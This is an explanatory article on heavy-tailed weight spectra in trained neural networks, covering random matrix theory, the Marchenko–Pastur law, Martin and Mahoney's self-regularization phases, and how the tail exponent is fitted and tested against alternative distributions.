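# Heavy-tailed weight spectra: do they show what a neural network has learned?

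## What is a weight spectrum, and what would pure chance produce?

A neural network is a chain of simple computations, called layers, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a weight matrix, a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and usually passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. Most of what a network learns in training is stored in these matrices. One layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a 9,216 by 4,096 matrix, or nearly 38 million weights. Matrices this large are hard to interpret one weight at a time, so researchers look for ways to summarize them.

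One such summary is the weight spectrum, which consists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers for each layer. These numbers measure how strongly the layer's weight matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For an untrained network, probability theory predicts their distribution almost exactly. After training, the distribution often has a long upper tail that the prediction lacks. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, interpreted the tail as a trace of correlations that the network had learned from its data. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Understanding the dispute requires a baseline, the spectrum of a matrix that contains only noise.

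### Training, in brief

One example is a small network from *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022). It takes in the 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour picture, passes them through three hidden layers of 512 units each, and produces ten outputs, one for each class of picture. A 512 by 512 matrix of weights connects each hidden layer to the next.

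Initialization is the choice of starting weights, here independent random numbers. The network is then trained by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program measures the network's error on a new small, random batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly. The batch size is the number of examples per step (32 in this network), and the learning rate scales the length of the step. The optimizer is the exact rule that turns the calculated directions into steps. Generalization is the network's performance on data not used in training.

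### From a matrix to its spectrum

Let W be a weight matrix with N rows and M columns, where N ≥ M (otherwise we transpose it). W has M perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and the factor by which it stretches or shrinks each one is a singular value. Squaring the singular values and dividing by N gives the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N. The weight spectrum is the histogram of these eigenvalues.

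The diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW/N measure the size of each column of W, and the other entries measure how much two columns vary together. If all columns had the same mean square σ² and no correlation, every eigenvalue would equal σ². An eigenvalue far above σ² indicates a pattern that many columns share, or a few columns that are much larger than the rest. The average of the eigenvalues equals the average squared weight, so if the overall size of the weights is fixed, larger top eigenvalues mean smaller ones elsewhere.

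### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Random columns are never exactly uncorrelated. Two columns of N random numbers have an accidental correlation of about 1/√N, and a matrix with 1,000 columns contains almost half a million pairs. Together these accidents spread the eigenvalues over a band, and the band does not shrink as the matrix grows, provided that the ratio Q = N/M stays the same. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the band for large matrices whose entries are independent and have equal, finite variance σ² (and mean zero). In the form that Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, use, the density of eigenvalues is

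ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between the two edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

and zero outside them. For a matrix of 4,000 by 1,000 with σ = 1, Q is 4 and 1/√Q is 0.5. The edges are then 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. Pure noise thus produces eigenvalues that differ by a factor of nine, and an eigenvalue of 2, twice the average, is no sign of learning. For a square matrix (Q = 1) the band runs from 0 to 4, and for a very elongated one it narrows towards σ².

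The law does not require the entries to follow a bell curve. Thamm and colleagues started their network from uniformly distributed weights, and its initial spectrum matched the law without any fitted parameters.

The band ends abruptly. Along any direction chosen in advance, the squared stretch divided by N is an average of N independent terms, so it lies close to σ². A much larger value requires a direction in which the rows happen to align. There are many directions, but the probability of a given excess falls exponentially with N, and practically none of them gives a value beyond λ₊. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) shows that, for Gaussian entries of variance 1, the expected largest singular value is at most √N + √M and the expected smallest is at least √N − √M. Squaring these bounds and dividing by N gives exactly the Marchenko–Pastur edges.

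The largest eigenvalue of a finite matrix still fluctuates slightly, in proportion to M to the power −2/3. Martin and Mahoney put this fluctuation at about 0.02 or less for the layers they studied, which had 400 columns or more. Finite size therefore does not explain an eigenvalue of 3 when the edge is at 2.25. The sharp edge does require extreme entries to be rare (technically, the entries must have a finite fourth moment), because a single enormous weight w makes the largest eigenvalue at least w²/N, whatever the other weights are.

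### How a signal produces spikes

Suppose that training adds to the noise a matrix in which every row is a multiple of one pattern. Such a matrix has rank one; a low-rank matrix combines a few patterns of this kind. Let θ² be the single non-zero eigenvalue that the added matrix would have on its own. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens to the sum when the matrices are large. With noise of variance 1, an eigenvalue leaves the bulk only if θ² exceeds 1/√Q, and it then settles at

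(1 + θ²)(1/Q + θ²) / θ²

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge. Their formulas also give the squared overlap between the direction of the largest eigenvalue and the true pattern, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For Q = 4, they give these values.

| Signal strength θ² | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 (at the edge) | 0 |
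| 0.5 | 2.25 (at the edge) | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.375 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

A spike is therefore good evidence of structure, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the weights are random. For example, a matrix can contain a signal of strength 0.25 without any eigenvalue leaving the bulk. Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network learns to imitate another network with random weights. Even if it did so perfectly, its spectrum would look like noise. The theorem also assumes that the signal is independent of the noise, which is only approximately true of a trained layer because each training step depends on the current weights.

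Some real layers fit this picture well. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, and examined a 2,450 by 500 layer. A Marchenko–Pastur curve ending near 3.5 fitted the bulk of the eigenvalues, a small share lay just above that edge, and separate spikes reached up to about 25. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, by contrast, the eigenvalues ran up to about 30, and the bulk decayed gradually into the tail with no visible edge. Noise plus a few spikes does not describe such a spectrum, so power laws are used instead.

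### What a power-law tail is

A quantity follows a power law if its density is proportional to x to the power −α. In practice this can hold only above some lower limit, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, explain, so one speaks of a power-law tail. The share of the tail that lies above a value x is

(x / x_min)^(1 − α)

where x_min is the lower limit. With α = 2, 10% of the tail eigenvalues exceed ten times the limit. With α = 4 the share is 0.1%. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail.

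A power-law tail with α = 2 falls off much more slowly than an exponential tail, even if both have half their members between the lower limit and twice that limit. Above ten times the limit, 10% of the power law's members remain, compared with only 0.2% of the exponential's. Above a hundred times the limit, the power law still has 1% and the exponential has effectively none.

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but many other curves look nearly straight over a short range. The range available for a test is often short. For example, a tail of 200 eigenvalues with α = 4 would on average contain only 0.2 eigenvalues beyond ten times its lower limit. Clauset and colleagues stress that fitting an exponent does not show whether the data follow a power law.

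### The shuffle test

A spectrum can have a heavy tail because some individual weights are extremely large, or because weights of ordinary size are arranged so that the columns share patterns. The shuffle test distinguishes between these causes by randomly permuting all the entries of the trained matrix, recomputing the spectrum, and comparing it with the original. Shuffling preserves every weight's value, and therefore the average eigenvalue, but destroys the arrangement, so if the tail disappears, it came from the arrangement.

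*SETOL* (2025), a theoretical work that builds on Martin and Mahoney's, shows the result for a fully connected layer of the image classifier VGG16. The original spectrum is strongly heavy-tailed, but shuffling the weights gives it the Marchenko–Pastur shape, with the largest eigenvalue at the edge of the bulk. According to the same work, the individual weights in trained layers almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails are only exponential. Extreme single weights therefore can't be the source of the heavy tail in such well-trained layers.

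Occasionally an eigenvalue remains outside the bulk after the shuffle. Prakash and Martin call these outliers correlation traps. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to ten million steps and found almost no traps while it was learning to generalize. The traps appeared later, when accuracy on new images fell again. They also note that some traps are harmless, which is not surprising, since traps can have mundane causes. *SETOL* points to unusually large weights or a mean that has drifted away from zero. A non-zero mean m acts as a rank-one signal of strength m²M, which shuffling cannot remove. In a 4,000 by 1,000 matrix with σ = 1, a mean of just over 0.022 is enough to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk.

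A tail that disappears when the weights are shuffled does not necessarily mean that the columns were correlated. Shuffling removes correlations between columns, but it also evens out differences in their size. If some columns are much larger than others, the spectrum can be wide and shrink on shuffling even when all the weights are independent. When the columns are correlated, the test does not show whether the data, the optimizer or something else caused the correlations.

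### Four claims that are often run together

Discussions of heavy-tailed spectra tend to move between four statements:

1. The tails are power laws.
2. The exponent tracks quality: networks with smaller α generalize better.
3. The directions that belong to the tail carry the function the network has learned.
4. The task causes the tail, and the training procedure does not.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Thamm and colleagues found that the tail was not a power law in most of the layers they examined, so the power-law claim fails for those layers. The claim about directions remains open, because the singular vectors that belong to the largest singular values departed clearly from the Gaussian pattern that noise would give, while most of the other vectors did not. Conversely, a matrix filled with independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed random numbers has a power-law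 spectrum without any training.

α can be useful even if the tail is not a true power law. A fitting program returns a number for any tail, and that number may rank networks correctly simply because it reflects how far the tail extends. But a correct ranking would not show which directions carry the learned function, because α depends only on the eigenvalues. Replacing all of a trained layer's singular vectors with random ones, while keeping the singular values, would leave α unchanged, but the network would generally stop working. *SETOL* therefore makes a separate assumption about directions, that the tail components alone can reproduce the network's test error, and tests it by experiment. A vector that looks non-random may carry the function, but confirming this requires removing that direction, or keeping only the tail, and measuring the accuracy.

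The claim about causes is the easiest to assume without noticing. Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet repeatedly on the same images, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2. As the batches shrank, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer went from indistinguishable from noise to close to heavy-tailed. Accuracy on new images improved over most of that range, so the tail and accuracy changed together even though the task stayed the same. They attribute this to small batches letting training extract finer correlations from the data, which would mean that the data still help cause the tail. That may be right, but an experiment that holds the data fixed cannot establish it. Another possibility is that the task determines which directions become large, while batch size and learning rate determine how large they become. In that case the tail directions would carry the learned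 function, but the exponent would still mostly reflect the training procedure. Separating the two influences requires varying the task with the procedure held fixed, and varying the procedure with the task held fixed.

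## What does heavy-tailed self-regularization claim?

Regularization is anything that keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training examples. Engineers often impose it, for instance by penalizing large weights. Martin and Mahoney argue that training itself also regularizes a network, and that the effect is visible in the weight spectrum. They call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization, or HT-SR.

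In one small experiment, Martin and Mahoney trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on small colour pictures. In one layer the largest eigenvalue rose from about 3.2 to about 7.2, while the sum of all the eigenvalues barely changed. The stable rank, which is that sum divided by the largest eigenvalue, therefore fell by about half. Martin and Mahoney take this to mean that the layer has become simpler and has less capacity to fit noise. That benefit is an inference, since the weights could also concentrate in directions that encode chance features of the training examples.

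### Noise plus signal

Martin and Mahoney model a trained weight matrix as a sum,

W ≈ W_rand + Δ

where W_rand has independent random entries (the noise) and Δ is the signal that training has added. Nobody can read the two parts off a trained matrix, because any matrix splits into a sum in countless ways. Martin and Mahoney instead infer the strength and form of Δ from the shape of the spectrum.

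When Δ is weak or combines only a few patterns, established theory predicts a Marchenko–Pastur bulk, perhaps with some spikes. That theory no longer applies when Δ is large and combines many patterns of different strengths, as it does in most of the large networks that Martin and Mahoney examined.

### The six phases

They sort spectra into five main phases and one degenerate case, which is why they speak of "5+1" phases.

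| Phase | Shape of the histogram | What Martin and Mahoney infer |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits everything, including the sharp edge | The signal is absent or too weak to show |
| Bleeding-out | A good fit, except for a small shelf of eigenvalues just above the edge | A medium-sized signal is starting to separate from the noise |
| Bulk plus spikes | A clean bulk, with a few eigenvalues well above it | A strong signal made of few patterns lies on top of the noise |
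| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the bulk slopes off into a tail | Correlations have spread beyond a few separate patterns |
| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko–Pastur curve fits, and the tail is roughly straight on logarithmic axes | The signal dominates, with correlations of every size |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues lie at zero | Regularization has gone too far, and the layer has lost directions it could use |

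The phases run from less to more self-regularization, but a network doesn't have to pass through all of them. LeNet5, for example, ended training with a bulk and spikes. In that phase, the edge of the bulk separates signal from noise. Martin and Mahoney compare this to Tikhonov regularization, a classical method that damps directions weaker than a chosen size. The heavy-tailed phase has no size that separates signal from noise, so they regard it as a new kind of regularization.

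Martin and Mahoney obtained all five main phases in one small network by changing only the batch size, and rank-collapse by adding an extreme penalty on the weights. So the phases do occur, but the borders between them depend partly on judgement. For one layer of that network, they counted nine spikes when they fitted the visible end of the bulk. When they fitted the region just below it, they counted 18, which could also be read as nine spikes and nine eigenvalues bleeding out of the bulk.

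A layer in the first phase, they add, can still belong to a network that classifies new examples fairly well.

### Why use random matrices with heavy-tailed entries?

Physicists often model strongly correlated systems with independent random variables drawn from heavy-tailed distributions. The variables are not a literal description of the system, but they can reproduce its large-scale statistics. Martin and Mahoney apply the same practice to the heavy-tailed phase. They treat the layer's spectrum as if it came from a matrix of independent entries w whose density falls off as

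1 / |w|^(1 + μ)

where μ is the tail index. A smaller μ means more frequent extreme entries.

The theory does not require the real weights to have a heavy-tailed distribution, and the Laplace fits showed that in well-trained layers they usually don't. The theorems on heavy-tailed matrices cover only matrices with independent entries, so using one to model a trained layer is an analogy.

The stand-in is useful because its behaviour falls into three universality classes. A universality class is a set of random matrices whose spectra agree at large size, whatever the other details of their entries. A short calculation shows where the classes come from. One enormous weight w produces an eigenvalue of about w²/N. An N by M matrix has NM weights, and the share of them larger than some size t falls as t to the power −μ. The expected number of eigenvalues above a high value λ is therefore proportional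 to

NM · (λN)^(−μ/2)

The corresponding density falls as λ to the power −(1 + μ/2), which gives the limiting relation between the two exponents:

α = 1 + μ/2

If the matrix grows while its proportions stay the same, the number of these outlying eigenvalues scales as N to the power 2 − μ/2. The number therefore grows when μ is below 4, stays roughly constant when μ is 4, and shrinks when μ is above 4.

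When μ is below 2 (very heavy-tailed), the entries have infinite variance and the largest ones shape the whole spectrum. The relation holds in the limit of infinitely large matrices, and Martin and Mahoney found that it also works well for matrices with only about 100 rows and columns.

For μ between 2 and 4 (moderately heavy-tailed), the number of outliers grows with the size of the matrix, but more slowly than the total number of eigenvalues. With μ = 3, a matrix with a hundred times as many rows and columns has a hundred times as many eigenvalues but only ten times as many outliers. Martin and Mahoney give the same power law as the limiting spectrum in this class. That claim is too strong. The variance is finite, so the limiting histogram follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the power law applies only to the outliers, which are a vanishing share of the eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney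 partly concede this when they note that the density of such eigenvalues can tend to zero while their number grows.

For μ above 4 (weakly heavy-tailed), the outliers disappear as the matrix grows, and the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk. A finite matrix can still have a short tail.

### What finite size does to the relation

Real layers are far from the limit, so Martin and Mahoney generated random matrices with a known μ and fitted α to their spectra. For matrices of 2,000 by 1,000, the fits followed the formula when μ was below 2, departed from it substantially when μ was between 2 and 4, and were unreliable when μ was above 4. For μ between 2 and 4, they therefore replaced the formula with α = aμ + b, where a and b depend on the size and shape of the matrix.

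The correction is large. The limiting formula would put the exponents of the middle class between 2 and 3, but *SETOL* puts them between 2 and 6. The fitted α for AlexNet's last layer is 3.02, which the formula would turn into a μ of about 4, but Martin and Mahoney matched the layer to a random matrix of the same shape with μ = 2.5. For the layer before it, they give a μ of about 2 in one place and at most about 3 in another. μ is thus a rough label for a layer, whereas α at least comes directly from a fit to the layer's eigenvalues.

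The analogy also fails for the overall size of the weights. A random matrix can match the shape of a layer's tail without matching this size. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, compared heavy-tailed random matrices with the layers of VGG11, an image classifier. In the random matrices, a heavier tail went with a larger sum of squared entries, because the same very large entries produced both. In VGG11, a heavier tail went with a smaller sum of squared weights, at least for exponents up to about 3.

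### The first survey of pretrained networks

The first empirical evidence came from published networks that other people had trained. In AlexNet, Martin and Mahoney fitted exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 to the three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. The middle layer, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, departed furthest from noise. No Marchenko–Pastur curve came close to fitting its spectrum, even when they freely adjusted both of the curve's parameters.

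InceptionV3, a later image classifier, was an exception. Its two layers had exponents of 5.26 and 4.48, and the first layer's histogram had two peaks. Martin and Mahoney suggested that the network might not be fully optimized and that further training could produce a true heavy tail. They may be right, but their explanation only excuses the exception until somebody tests it by training the network further.

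Of 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language-processing networks, more than 80% had an α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others had an α below 6. Rank-collapse was rare, with a smallest singular value close to zero in six of the image layers and none of the language layers. In 2019 Martin and Mahoney reported results for nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 network designs. α was between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of these matrices and below 2 for another 10–20%, with extremes from about 1.5 to 10 or more.

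This regularity is the strongest observation behind the theory, but the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Many of the networks belong to a few families of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Almost all of them also performed well enough to be published, so the survey can show that heavy tails are common in good networks but not that worse networks lack them.

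### From "heavier is better" to an ideal exponent

Two predictions followed. The first is that large, well-trained networks in general will have heavy-tailed spectra. Martin and Mahoney (2019) use the words "speculate" and "conjecture" for this prediction in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*. The second is that a smaller α indicates a better layer, because it reflects stronger correlations learned from the data.

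In the 2018 version, the sign of too much regularization was rank-collapse rather than a particular exponent. Later versions set the ideal at α = 2. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) describes layers above 2 as stable but possibly too weakly correlated, and layers below 2 as overfitted, meaning they fit peculiarities of the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Martin presents the ideal value as an empirical finding with supporting arguments from statistics and physics.

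As α falls to 2 and below, the largest eigenvalue makes up much more of the tail. If 200 tail eigenvalues are placed exactly where a power law would put them, the largest makes up about 2% of their sum when α = 4, about 17% when α = 2, and about 61% when α = 1.5. One or two directions can therefore outweigh all the others in a layer with α well below 2, and it is plausible that such a layer has become too specialized.

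The exact boundary is harder to defend. *SETOL* justifies it by saying that a power law has infinite variance when α is below 2. But the variance is already infinite when α is below 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. A criterion based on variance would put the boundary at 3, leaving two of AlexNet's three layers on the wrong side.

The first survey also contains three layers with exponents just under 2 (1.95, 1.97 and 1.98). They belong to versions of the VGG networks that use batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. The matching layers in the plain versions have exponents of 2.17 to 2.19, yet the plain versions are less accurate. Differences this small may be fitting error, but they make it difficult to treat 2 as a hard cutoff for a single layer, which is how Prakash and Martin (2026) describe it in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*.

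Prakash and Martin's own experiments are the most direct evidence for the overfitting reading. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and does well on new ones only much later. In a small digit recogniser, the exponent α, averaged over two layers, was 4.0 before the network generalized, 2.9 near its best accuracy and 1.1 after its accuracy on new images had fallen again. This decline agrees with the theory, although the exponent near the best accuracy was not very close to 2. After accuracy fell, one layer had a fitted α of 0.9, which is impossible for a power law without an upper cutoff. The fit had probably failed, and Prakash and Martin warn that correlation traps, the outliers that survive shuffling, can interfere with it.

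In their second experiment, Prakash and Martin trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Its spectra were extremely heavy-tailed even while it handled new sums well, and when its accuracy later collapsed, α rose above 2. They interpret the rise as forgetting, and the earlier spectra as strong memorization of the rule. Since a collapse can accompany either a fall or a rise in α, the exponent alone does not identify which state a network is in.

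### What a large exponent means

A large α is usually taken to mean that a layer is undertrained, but there is no agreed threshold. Prakash and Martin call spectra random-like once α reaches about 5 or 6, and say that the limit depends on the shape of the matrix. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), which applies the theory to a different problem, sets the threshold at 4. A layer with α = 5 could therefore count as healthy or as undertrained. Martin calls the warning bands in his plots heuristic.

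*SETOL* more cautiously calls exponents above 6 uninformative. A tail that steep contains too few eigenvalues to measure, and random matrices with quite different values of μ can give similar fits. "Uninformative" is safer than "undertrained" because showing that a layer is undertrained would require training it further and finding that the network improves.

### What the theory leaves open

Martin and Mahoney describe the heavy tails but don't settle what produces them. One candidate they mention from physics is self-organized criticality, in which a system reaches a tipping point on its own, as a growing sandpile steepens until it sheds avalanches of all sizes. Another is jamming, the sudden locking of densely packed grains. They also compare training to a spin glass, a disordered magnet with many competing arrangements, near the point where its behaviour changes. All of these can involve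 power laws, and in 2019 they wrote that "we can not say which mechanism, if any, is at play".

One argument for self-organized criticality is that changing a single setting, the batch size, takes a network's weight spectrum from spikes to a heavy tail. This is weak support, because self-organized critical systems are supposed to reach their critical state without anyone adjusting a setting. If a heavy tail appears only when the batches are very small, the network looks more like a system that someone has tuned.

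The method may also not apply to badly overfitted networks. Random matrix theory describes typical members of a large collection, so applying it to one trained matrix assumes that the matrix is typical of what the same training would produce. Physicists call this property self-averaging. Martin and Mahoney warned in 2018 that severe overtraining might destroy it, and left the question for later work. Martin now proposes that it breaks down below α = 2. If he is right, the exponent could still warn of overfitting there, but the theory that gave it its original meaning would no longer reliably describe the layer.

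## How is the tail exponent measured, and are the tails power laws?

Many published values of α come from WeightWatcher, an open-source program developed from Martin and Mahoney's theory. It reads a trained network's weights and needs no training or test data. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) describes the procedure's five steps.

1. Extract the matrices. A fully connected layer is already a matrix. A convolutional layer, which passes a small window over an image, has a separate matrix for each position in the window, so a 3 by 3 window gives nine matrices.
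2. Compute the eigenvalues of each matrix.
3. Choose the lower limit of the tail, λ_min. The program tries many candidates, fits a power law above each, and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. Estimate α by maximum likelihood, which means finding the exponent that makes the observed tail eigenvalues most probable.
5. Average α over the layers, leaving out any layer with an α of 8 or more.

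For each point in the tail, the fitted power law predicts the share of eigenvalues that lie below that point. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in the third step is the largest gap between the predicted share and the actual share. A distance of 0.05 means that the predicted share is never off by more than five percentage points.

WeightWatcher splits the weights of a convolutional layer into several matrices, while Thamm and colleagues unfold them into one large matrix. For a layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and a 3 by 3 window, WeightWatcher examines nine 128 by 128 matrices, and the unfolding method gives a single 1,152 by 128 matrix. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts different spectra for these shapes even if all the weights are random, so an exponent for a convolutional layer means little unless we know which method produced it.

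### The estimator and its errors

The estimate in the fourth step has a simple formula,

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail and the sum runs over all of them. Only ratios of eigenvalues enter the formula, so multiplying every weight in the layer by a constant leaves α unchanged. This is what makes α a shape metric.

Suppose a tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, with λ_min = 1. Their logarithms are 0, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.79. The estimate is 1 + 5/4.79, or about 2.04, almost exactly Martin's ideal value of 2. Removing just the largest eigenvalue lowers the sum to 2.48 and raises the estimate to 1 + 4/2.48, or about 2.61, well above the ideal.

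The estimate also depends on the lower limit. If the tail starts at 1.5 instead of 1, the estimate from the same numbers is 2.26. Whether the eigenvalue at the lower limit counts as part of the tail also affects the result. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called the Hill estimator, which excludes that eigenvalue and gives 1.84 on the five numbers above.

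These effects shrink as the tail grows. In a tail of 200 eigenvalues with the same exponent, removing one at ten times the lower limit changes α by less than 0.01. For independent observations, the standard error of the estimate is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.47 for the five eigenvalues. With α = 3 it is 0.28 for a tail of 50 and 0.14 for a tail of 200. This formula takes λ_min as known, so the real uncertainty is larger.

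Some layers in real networks have very few eigenvalues. A network that sorts images into ten classes has only ten in its last layer, and the tail may contain even fewer. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained 100 copies of a small digit recogniser, changing only the random starting weights. In the larger layers, the standard deviation of α between copies was below 0.4. In the last layer, the average α was an unremarkable 3.8, but their reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 8. An α from such a layer provides almost no information about that layer, and it can also distort an average over the whole network.

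Large exponents are hard to measure even in large layers. In their 2018 survey, Martin and Mahoney wrote that the estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. Most of the fully connected layers in their image classifiers fall in or very near that range. But users of WeightWatcher commonly treat exponents from 2 to 6 as healthy, and more than half of that interval is above 3.5, where the estimator is unreliable.

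The choice of λ_min can also fail without any sign of it in the final α. For the third fully connected layer of VGG16, which Martin and Mahoney call a nearly ideal example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has a clear minimum, and the best λ_min lies near the peak of the distribution. They also show two layers from a contest on predicting generalization where the minimum is much less distinct, though the program still returns an α for both. One has an incompletely developed tail, and they concede that a bulk with spikes may describe it better than a power law. In the other, the tail breaks off so early that a straight line fits only a small range, and many different values of λ_min give similarly poor fits.

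### Do the tails pass a test?

In the first of two tests for power laws, Thamm and colleagues measured how steeply the tail falls at each point, averaging over 20 neighbouring eigenvalues, and plotted the result along the tail. A power law appears as a flat stretch in this plot, called a Hill plot, because its exponent is the same everywhere. They found no convincing flat stretch in a small fully connected network, AlexNet or a reduced version of AlexNet. In VGG19, a larger image classifier, the middle of the tail had a roughly constant slope, corresponding to an α of about 2, but the slope steepened to the equivalent of an α of about 3 among the largest eigenvalues.

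They then ran formal tests on eight layers. The first test asks whether a power law is plausible at all. It generates 2,500 artificial samples from the fitted power law, fits each of them in the same way, and counts how many lie at least as far from their own fits as the real data. If fewer than 5% do, the power law is rejected. The second test compares the power law with a truncated power law, whose density is proportional to

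λ^(−α) · e^(−λ/c)

This curve looks like a power law well below the cutoff c and falls off exponentially above it. The test compares the probability of the observed eigenvalues under each of the two candidates.

| Layer | Fitted α | p-value of the power law | Is the truncated version significantly better? | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, second fully connected | 2.51 | 0.002 | Yes | Rejected |
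| Reduced AlexNet, second convolutional | 2.14 | 0.96 | No | Accepted |
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 2.29 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second fully connected | 2.25 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third fully connected | 3.02 | 0.999 | No | Accepted |
| VGG19, first fully connected | 2.27 | 0.001 | No | Rejected |
| VGG19, second fully connected | 2.19 | 0.0007 | No | Rejected |
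| VGG19, third fully connected | 2.07 | 0.06 | Yes | Rejected |

Only one of the seven fully connected layers passed. Five of the other six failed the first test, which means the power law fitted them too poorly, whether or not the truncated version fitted better.

The exponents for AlexNet and VGG19 match those in Martin and Mahoney's 2018 survey to two decimals. The two groups measured the same thing but drew opposite conclusions because they asked different questions. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a truncated power law, and reported which fit best. In every layer it was a power law, pure or truncated. But the best fit among several candidates can still be poor, as seems to have happened in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers.

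The test can reject a power law that is still a good approximation, because it detects small deviations when there are many eigenvalues. VGG19's first fully connected layer has 4,096 eigenvalues, and Martin and Mahoney's fit has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of only 0.025. The distance for AlexNet's first fully connected layer is 0.053, which is harder to dismiss.

The tests also assume independent observations, but eigenvalues tend to repel one another, which spaces them more evenly than independent draws. Thamm and colleagues confirmed this repulsion in trained layers, where the gaps between neighbouring singular values followed the pattern of a random matrix. A true power law should therefore pass the first test more easily than the p-values suggest, which, if anything, strengthens the five rejections.

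### Why does a truncated power law often fit better?

A truncated power law can never fit worse than a pure one, because it has an extra parameter, the cutoff, and becomes a pure power law when the cutoff is infinite. A better fit is therefore evidence of truncation only if the improvement is significant.

There is also a physical reason to expect a cutoff: a pure power law has no upper limit, but the eigenvalues of a real layer add up to a fixed total set by the size of its weights. The lower the exponent, the sooner this constraint matters. With α = 2 and 1,000 eigenvalues in the tail, a pure power law would typically put the largest at about 1,000 times the tail's lower limit.

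In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Thamm and colleagues' fit starts at about 0.42 and the largest eigenvalue is about 30, a factor of only about 70. If a quarter of the layer's eigenvalues belonged to the tail, a pure power law with the fitted exponent of 2.29 would typically extend over a factor of more than 200. Martin and Mahoney themselves quote a rule of thumb from the physicist Didier Sornette that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over at least two to three powers of ten on both axes, and this layer falls slightly short of that.

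Martin and Mahoney's 2018 fits show the same dependence on the exponent. A truncated power law fit better than a pure one in ten layers of their image classifiers, all in VGG networks and all with an α of 2.18 or less. The pure power law fit better in every layer with a larger α. It therefore does worst near α = 2, the ideal value in the later theory.

The α reported for a layer also depends on which curve was fitted. In a truncated power-law fit, the exponential factor accounts for part of the tail's decline, so α is usually smaller than in a pure power-law fit to the same eigenvalues.

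### The 2026 tests

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the power law with the same four alternatives on a larger set of layers. They first pooled each layer's eigenvalues across the 100 copies of their digit recogniser, which gave 51,200 eigenvalues for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the last. In the first five layers, the power law fitted better than the exponential but clearly worse than the log-normal, the stretched exponential and the truncated power law. In the last layer, it fitted worse than all four.

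Pooling makes the comparison very sensitive, but a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. Such a mixture would have an especially heavy far end, because the smallest exponents dominate there. The pooled data instead fit a truncated curve better, which has a lighter far end, so mixed exponents alone are unlikely to explain the result. A better defence of the theory is that it does not predict power laws here, since Martin and Mahoney expect small networks to have a bulk with spikes and only large ones to have heavy tails.

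The tests on large networks are therefore more relevant. Mason-Williams and colleagues fitted 345 layers from five published networks: the image classifiers ResNet34 and ViT, and the language models GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. Adding up their results gives these counts.

| Rival | Layers where the power law fits better | Layers where the rival fits better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
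| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 50 | 295 |

None of the 345 layers gave significant evidence for a pure power law over a truncated one, which was expected because the pure form is a special case of the truncated form. None gave significant evidence for a power law over a log-normal either, which is more informative. The logarithm of a log-normal quantity follows a bell curve, and its tail can look straight over a short range on logarithmic axes.

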